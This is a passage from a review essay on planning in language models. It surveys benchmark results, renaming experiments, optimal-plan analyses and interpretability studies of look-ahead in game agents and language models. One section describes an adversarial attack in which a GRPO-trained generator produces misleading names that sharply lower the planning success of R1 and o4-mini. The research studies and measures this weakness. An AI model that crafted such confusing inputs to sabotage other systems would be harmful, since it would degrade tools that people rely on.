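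But recognition does not seem to explain the high score. With random names, Gemini's total fell by seven both in the four domains it never recognized (from 141 to 134) and in the four it did (from 104 to 97). Small differences in single domains mean little, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini even solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

Obfuscation did make the model work harder. Gemini wrote many more reasoning tokens on these tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

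#### The price of a plan

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. For a company that already has its problem in PDDL, a classical planner is still the sensible choice. The comparison matters because a general-purpose model reached this level without being built for planning.

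### Results from late 2026

The newest models have done well at solving sliding puzzles without tools or feedback. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used 4×4 boards on which numbered tiles move one at a time into a single empty space. Some boards also had blocked cells. Models had to write the entire solution in one response, and the prompt asked for the shortest one. The main test had 320 boards whose shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

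| Model | Attempts solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The three strongest models made no mistakes in 960 attempts each. They also solved every board in a harder set that needed 50 or 60 moves, but less efficiently. Astra's solutions averaged 126 moves where 55 would have been enough. Most of the weaker models' failures were series of legal moves that didn't end at the goal. Luna and Haiku solved only 10% and 12% of the harder boards.

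Solutions that always work but take twice as many moves as necessary may come from a fixed procedure, such as placing the tiles row by row, as many people do, but Cheng and Ling did not examine how the models found their solutions. They also selected boards that can be solved without ever moving a tile further from its place. This let them prove which solutions were shortest, but it excluded boards where a player must temporarily move a tile further away, which test foresight most directly.

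Other kinds of spatial puzzles remain difficult. In *MindTopo* (2026), which tests understanding of knots, enclosures and similar relations, GPT-6 Astra had the best average on planning tasks, at only 49.8%. It scored 81.9% on the easy tasks, where people scored 99.9%, and 17.7% on the hard ones. Astra also averaged only 59.5% on the benchmark's reasoning questions, so part of the difficulty probably comes from understanding the spatial arrangement rather than from planning.

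Performance also varies widely between domains. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (June 2026) reports success rates for direct planning of 6% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and 56% to 98% for Claude 4.6, depending on the tasks. It identifies Blocksworld as a domain where performance drops sharply.

### Long plans with few choices

Language models sometimes fail on planning problems that involve hardly any choice. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box between them. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120b on corridors of 5 to 100 cells, with at most 32,768 tokens per answer. Accuracy fell sharply when the solution took more than about 25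 moves.

The paper's own analysis suggests that this is a problem with counting, although the paper describes it as a fundamental constraint on planning ahead. The corridor appears in the prompt as a row of identical symbols, and the model has to count them. If it had a 2% chance of slipping at each symbol, it would get a corridor of 25 cells right 60% of the time and one of 100 cells 13% of the time. Monti and colleagues also let GPT-5-mini describe the puzzle in PDDL and call a classical planner to solve it. This helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length.

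The limit of 25 moves is not general either. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps for the competition tasks, where the files name every object and position. The best models of late 2026 solved every sliding puzzle that needed 40 moves or more. SokoBench is better evidence that some 2025 models had trouble reading long rows of symbols than that models have a general limit on planning. However, it also found that models sometimes repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens, which is a failure to keep track of what they had already tried.

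#### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A similar dispute began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. Accuracy was high on easy versions, declined as the puzzles got harder and eventually collapsed to zero. Near the collapse, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had tokens left to use. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

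Critics replied that some of the failures came from the test itself. One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of $n$ disks between pegs. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. A model with a limit of 64,000 tokens would have fewer than two tokens per move, so it could not have written out the answer even with the right method. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen, reported that models could instead write a short program that prints the solution. Lawsen also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travelers and a boat for three had no solution, but the test counted every answer to them as a failure.

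These objections invalidate the results for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain all of the failures. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi started to fall at sizes where the full solution would still have fitted within the limit. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help much, so they had difficulty carrying out a long procedure as well as finding one. SokoBench reproduced the three stages of success, decline and collapse, but not the shorter traces, since its models wrote more as the corridors grew longer.

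### Names chosen to mislead

Renaming experiments bear more directly on Kambhampati's argument, because they change only the words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks several times, each time replacing more of the names with meaningless ones. It solved 27 with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. The model never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions. The experiment was well controlled, but the model is old. Qwen 2.5-72B dates from 2024 and did not have R1's kind of reasoning training, and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens.

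Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested stronger models with names designed to confuse them. They trained a small language model to invent new names for the actions, objects and relations in a task. The training used GRPO, the policy-gradient method behind R1, and the main reward came when another model, given the renamed task, failed to solve it. A conventional solver checked that every renamed task still had a solution. The names then went to models that had played no part in the training:

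| Task and model | Original names | Random words | Optimized names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlocking a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |

The second task is very simple, since the model only has to fetch a key and open a door with it, yet bad names reduced success to about one attempt in seven. The names would not have affected a system that followed only the rules.

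In a further experiment, Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 only to say what the strange names probably meant. It recovered most of the meanings, even for the names that had misled it most, and then succeeded at a high rate on tasks rewritten with its own translations. R1 could interpret the rules and could also plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Its success on the renamed Blocksworld tasks also rose from 33% to 76% when it was given a validator's feedback and up to three attempts.

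So a model may score low on an obfuscated task because it has been misled about what the actions do. A low score alone does not show that it is retrieving instead of planning. Being easily misled is still a serious practical weakness, because real tasks often have unhelpful or misleading labels. It is unclear how far this applies to the newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well with random strings in the competition tasks, but Obadinma and Zhu did not test it, and optimized names are much harder than random ones.

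### Valid plans and shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. This always works and requires almost no foresight. Finding the shortest plan is harder, because the planner has to know which blocks it can leave where they are.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks for which they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. In most of them, each tower held at most one target block, and the goal was to stack the targets in a given order. The lowest target stayed on the table. The shortest plan then has

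$$C=\sum_{b}2\,d(b)+2(n-1)$$

actions, where $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$ and $n$ is the number of targets. Every covering block takes two actions to remove, and every target after the first takes two to place. If two targets have seven and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

The task resembles the star graph on which next-token training fails. The table is the center, each tower is a path, and the prompt lists the blocks in scrambled order. To find out what is on top of a target, the model has to trace a chain of scattered facts. Gemini's results depended on the type of task:

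| Type of task | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|
| One target, increasingly tall towers | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| Towers, height and targets all increasing | 16 of 33 | 16 |
| One target in every tower, more and more towers | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| Two targets in every tower | 18 of 50 | 5 |

These counts come from the appendix. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for the tasks in the last two rows, which does not match the counts. Many of the tasks were enormous, so the number of failures alone is not very informative.

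When the towers could be dealt with one at a time, Gemini's plans were usually either the shortest possible or invalid. When each tower held two targets and the order of work mattered across towers, its valid plans were mostly 25% to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model has an efficient procedure for the simple case and uses a wasteful one when that procedure doesn't apply. In support of this view, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whether that plan was short or long. A search through many alternatives would normally need more tokens per step as the problem grew, so the steady ratio suggests that the model was following a procedure it had already learned. Results were broadly similar when the blocks were described as an abstract graph, so the procedure probably doesn't depend on words such as "block" and "table".

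The paper also reports that Gemini far outperformed classical planners, but this comparison is weak because the planners had only 60 seconds per task. With 30 minutes in the competition study, one of them, LAMA, solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks. Even with 60 seconds, LAMA found the shortest plan for the tasks with eight and ten towers of two targets each, while Gemini's plans were 31% and 25% longer.

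### Acting, and knowing when to stop

Writing a plan is easier to test than using one. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) described 50 tasks in ordinary language and kept the PDDL version hidden for checking. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it used tools to inspect or change the current state, and any impossible action ended the attempt.

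The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan but only 40% by acting, even though a model that acts could read the task, write the same complete plan and then carry it out. The agents changed their environment far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt without clearly improving results. The study covered four models, one of them the small and old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer models might do considerably better.

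Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognized this in fewer than 10% of attempts. On unsolvable Blocksworld tasks, o1 also did poorly, scoring 27%. A model can solve a task by finding one sequence of actions that works, but to establish that a task is unsolvable, it has to rule out every sequence through a systematic search or a general argument. A model that relies on familiar procedures has no obvious way to do this, and it will tend to produce a plan anyway.

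### What a solved task can show

If a model solves newly generated tasks and a validator confirms its plans, then it can plan in the sense of performance. Memory of particular solutions can't explain valid plans of several hundred steps for tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. The general claim that language models can't plan was reasonable in 2023 but no longer holds for the best models.

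The plans alone do not show whether a model searched or followed a well-practiced procedure, but the results by domain give some hints. Gemini and GPT-5 did best where one routine solves every task, as in Spanner, and much worse in Sokoban, where a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. That pattern fits procedures better than deep search, but Scorpion Maidu, which does search, also solved fewer than half of the Sokoban tasks. A more direct answer requires examining the network while it plans.

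These tests also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 comes from its training on problems that require reasoning. This is plausible and fits o1's results, but successive models also differ in size, training data and how many tokens they write before answering. A proper test would give the same new tasks to one model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same token limit. DeepSeek made this kind of comparison for mathematics with R1-Zero, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test the model that R1 was trained from. Their results do extend R1's counterexample from mathematics to formal planning, since R1 solved 157 competition tasks without having learned a value function.

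Work outside the benchmarks supports the same conclusion. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), a formal version passed computer proof checkers. These tasks required many steps that depend on one another, and Claude could not have retrieved a proof that didn't yet exist. But software agents can run their code, read the error messages and try again, so their success comes from both planning ahead and the kind of replanning that helped Google's robots recover from failed actions.

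## Looking for planning inside the network

Because plans and written traces are only indirect evidence of look-ahead, researchers also examine a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input. In one test, they try to read a future step from the activations. In another, they change the activations that seem to represent that step and check whether the network's current choice changes too.

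### Reading a plan and changing it

Researchers usually look for planning with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the future from the network's activations, such as the word a model will write five tokens later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting by twos takes no planning. A probe can also work out the answer by itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights.

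Changing the activations is a stronger test, but it matters which outputs change. Hanna and Ameisen require two effects before they call something planning. The representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably still write "is", so the representation did not guide the choice of an earlier word.

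Interventions can also mislead, because a strong enough change can force outputs that the network would never produce by itself. Researchers therefore also try random changes of the same size for comparison. Suppressing a representation that arose naturally gives better evidence of what the network normally does than adding a new one.

### A Sokoban agent that plans

The clearest case from reinforcement learning is a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that solves 97.3% of new levels with four boxes on an 8×8 grid. The agent has no search program and no built-in simulator of the game.

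The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan as a kind of map. For each square, the map would record whether and in which direction a box will later leave it, and whether and from which side the agent will step onto it. They trained probes on the 32 activations for a single square in one layer. In the best layer, the probes predicted box movements with an average F1 score (a measure combining completeness and precision) of 0.93 out of 1. Probes given only the square's visible contents scored 0.25.

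That baseline is weak, because one square's contents reveal little about the rest of the board. When the probes could also use the eight neighboring squares, the baseline rose to 0.52, while the score from the activations barely changed, at 0.95. The activations for one square therefore already contained information about what would happen around it. The agent did not seem to store a list of upcoming moves, since probes predicting its action several steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline.

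As the agent computed, routes in the decoded maps grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a longer route that worked replaced a blocked one. These are selected examples, but Bush and colleagues tested the effect of extra thinking time more systematically. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. The maps became more accurate predictions of what the agent later did. The agent also solved more of the harder levels with the extra time, and it began to benefit in this way at about the same point in training as it developed the maps.

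To test whether the maps guided behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on that route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
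|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did far better than random vectors. Random vectors still succeeded often, presumably because anything that disrupts the short route leaves only the long one. In the published examples, the decoded map also switched to the long route, although the researchers had marked only its first square. This is strong evidence of look-ahead at run time.

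Bush and colleagues trained the agent with IMPALA, an actor-critic method (a policy gradient with a critic), so their result is not evidence for Q-learning. The trained agent chooses its moves from the policy's output and does not use the critic.

The agent also has a recurrent design that language models lack. Its layers run three times per move and pass their memory on to the next move, so it can keep working on the same board. A language model has to write more tokens to continue a computation. The agent's memory has the same 8×8 layout as the board, which suits this kind of map. Recurrence may not be essential, because in a preliminary test the researchers found similar plans in a network of 24 blocks without recurrence, and the plans improved from one block to the next.

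### Look-ahead in a chess network

Evidence also comes from a chess network whose design is closer to that of language models. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero with its external search switched off. Leela is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square as a token and chooses a move in a single pass. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

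They replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. In the later middle layers, the square that mattered most was often the one where Leela's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one of these layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the most sensitive unrelated square lowered the log odds by only 0.55. A probe identified where the second move would land in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

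Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play, in positions they selected for difficulty. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 paper on the same network, argues that learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so a network may work out a good continuation and still not play it.

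Leela shows that a transformer can look ahead without writing anything down. But it learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's tree search, so it is not an example of Q-learning. Look-ahead may also be unusually useful in chess.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence from a language model concerns rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes a couplet. The first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line with "a starving rabbit". Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

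The researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's activity with 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word and to the word "like" earlier in the line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which changed the likely last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. In one published example, adding "rabbit" produced a line that ended with "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

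Because the earlier words changed along with the last one, this is backward as well as forward planning. The model also represented two candidates before committing to either, which is a small case of look-ahead at run time. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

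The plan also covers only a seven-word line, and it leaves room for error because many different lines could lead to "rabbit". But in the wedding example, one badly filled table ruins everything that follows. Claude 3.5 Haiku was not trained to write long reasoning traces, and the study did not compare it with an earlier version from before reinforcement learning.

### Preparation for later tokens

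Next-token training can encourage a limited kind of preparation, because later positions in a text read the activations from earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the prediction loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. The terms with $j>i$ reward the network for storing something at one position that will help at a later one. They don't reward it for choosing a better token, because the training text has already fixed every token.

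Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why activations might contain useful information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something it doesn't need yet. With breadcrumbs, what it computes for the next token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models without the terms in which $j>i$. On an artificial task that required advance computation, normal training nearly eliminated the error, while myopic models did little or no better than always answering zero.

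The result was very different on ordinary text, where a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what small models carry forward. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

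*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It found that in Gemma 2, features that served the immediate prediction contributed more to predicting tokens up to five positions ahead than pre-cached features did. A probe that decodes the next few words from the network's activations may therefore be detecting side effects of ordinary next-token prediction.

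In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mainly encoded information about the next few tokens, while models trained on path-finding encoded much more about distant ones. Average results on web text could therefore understate how far ahead a model plans when a problem requires it.

### Larger models and longer plans

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". It has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". All the models did well when the right article was "a", but the smallest ones always wrote "a". Only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time.

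Suppressing the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an" where they had been right. Multiplying the features' activity by five corrected many failures, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The features had much less effect when the researchers froze the rest of the network, so they worked partly through other features that choose between "a" and "an". This is planning in both of the required senses, but only one word ahead.

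Couplets gave weaker results. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Changing the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line made it use the new sound in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme did not prepare for it, since the steered model was just as likely to find that rhyme when the researchers gave it the original words instead. It apparently wrote most of the line first, then looked back for the rhyme sound near the end. In a minority of couplets, features for a specific word did seem to shape a short phrase, such as "in the night".

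This differs from what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different models and measures, but model size may be part of it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and measured how much better the probes did at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the model with one billion parameters to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. Probe results alone don't show that a model uses the information, but Hanna and Ameisen's interventions showed a similar trend. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest systems may plan considerably further ahead.

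### Renamed actions in a reasoning model

The studies above examine models while they write ordinary text or choose moves. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) instead examines QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces, as it works on Blocksworld puzzles with misleading names. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those with the first set of misleading names. Across 15 sets of names, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%.

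The researchers averaged the activations at every mention of an action, such as "attack" for picking up a block, and repeated this at different points in the trace. Early on, the activations differed greatly between sets of names, but as the trace continued, different words for the same action came to have similar representations. The similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans.

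Kharlapenko and colleagues then took representations from late in successful traces and added them early in the traces for other puzzles. This raised accuracy, especially when they averaged the representations across the different sets of names. The gain reached about ten percentage points in some cases but was smaller on average. Even random noise helped in the early layers, perhaps because it weakened the words' misleading meanings, but the learned representations did better than noise in the later layers.

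Other results were less decisive. Subtracting the learned representations lowered accuracy only 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The model also stayed reasonably accurate when a single vector replaced the representations of all the actions, so it must have recovered much of their meaning from elsewhere.

These experiments show that QwQ gradually develops representations of what the actions mean and that these help it solve the puzzle. They don't show look-ahead, because they examined representations of actions in general, not of particular future steps. A model needs a representation of what "attack" does to plan with it, but it could have that representation without planning ahead.

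When QwQ's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, read the traces that QwQ had written, its representations adapted in much the same way as QwQ's, only slightly more slowly. Yet the base model solved none of the renamed puzzles by itself. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught QwQ to write text that uses this ability to adapt, rather than creating it.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

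There is good reason to expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning. A model trained this way has to continue from its own mistake if it writes "a" before "accountant", whereas next-token training supplies the correct "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this difference may put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test the idea.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes close to such a test. It compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on 24 short programming tasks that the tuned version could solve. An analysis of the tuned model's features indicated that it planned on 13 tasks and improvised on the other 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been spread at random across the 24 tasks, there would have been only about a 1% chance of all six being planned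 tasks.

This suggests that later training strengthened planning, although the planning tasks may simply have been harder. The base model could often plan on these tasks too, so the ability did not come entirely from later training. Instruction tuning also differs from the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning traces.

Other comparisons look at what models write or how well they perform:

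- *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models a plan for each mathematics problem. The base model did worse with the plan on four of five benchmarks, while versions trained with reinforcement learning largely kept their accuracy.
- *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) followed an agent whose supervised training had taught it either to write one plan or to compare two. Before reinforcement learning, it used the fixed comparison in about three-quarters of episodes. After 100 training steps it had almost stopped doing so. It now wrote one plan, predicted the outcome, and added a second plan if it expected the first to fail.
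- *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) intervened on the base model of a model trained with reinforcement learning, using hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

The imaginative agent is the best of these examples of reinforcement learning affecting when a model compares possible futures, but it compares them in text that supervised training had already taught it to write. No published study appears to have both read and altered a language model's representations of future steps before and after reinforcement learning.

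A decisive experiment would train a pretrained model with reinforcement learning and save copies throughout training, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. A second version of the same pretrained model would receive ordinary next-token training on the same successful answers, to separate the effect of the reward from that of extra practice. A third would be trained by Q-learning, with the same rewards and a similar amount of computation. Without this third version, the experiment could show that reinforcement learning teaches planning, but not whether learned Q-values help.

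The task could be a variant of the star graph in which some branches are blocked. Suppose one branch reaches the goal and another is blocked three steps later. Researchers would find the activations that represent the block, move that representation to the other branch, and check whether the model's first step changes, using random changes of the same size as a control. They would run the test once with the model answering directly and once after every version had read the same written trace, so differences in the text could not explain the result.

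If the first step changed only in the versions trained with reinforcement learning, that training would have taught the model to look ahead. If it changed just as often in the pretrained model, reinforcement learning would at most have taught it to use an existing ability better. If probes could read the block but moving it never changed the first step, the information would probably be a breadcrumb.

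The main obstacle is technical. Feature networks like those in the rhyme studies take a lot of compute to train, and few are publicly available for large models. Probes need much less compute, but researchers have to decide in advance which future steps to look for.
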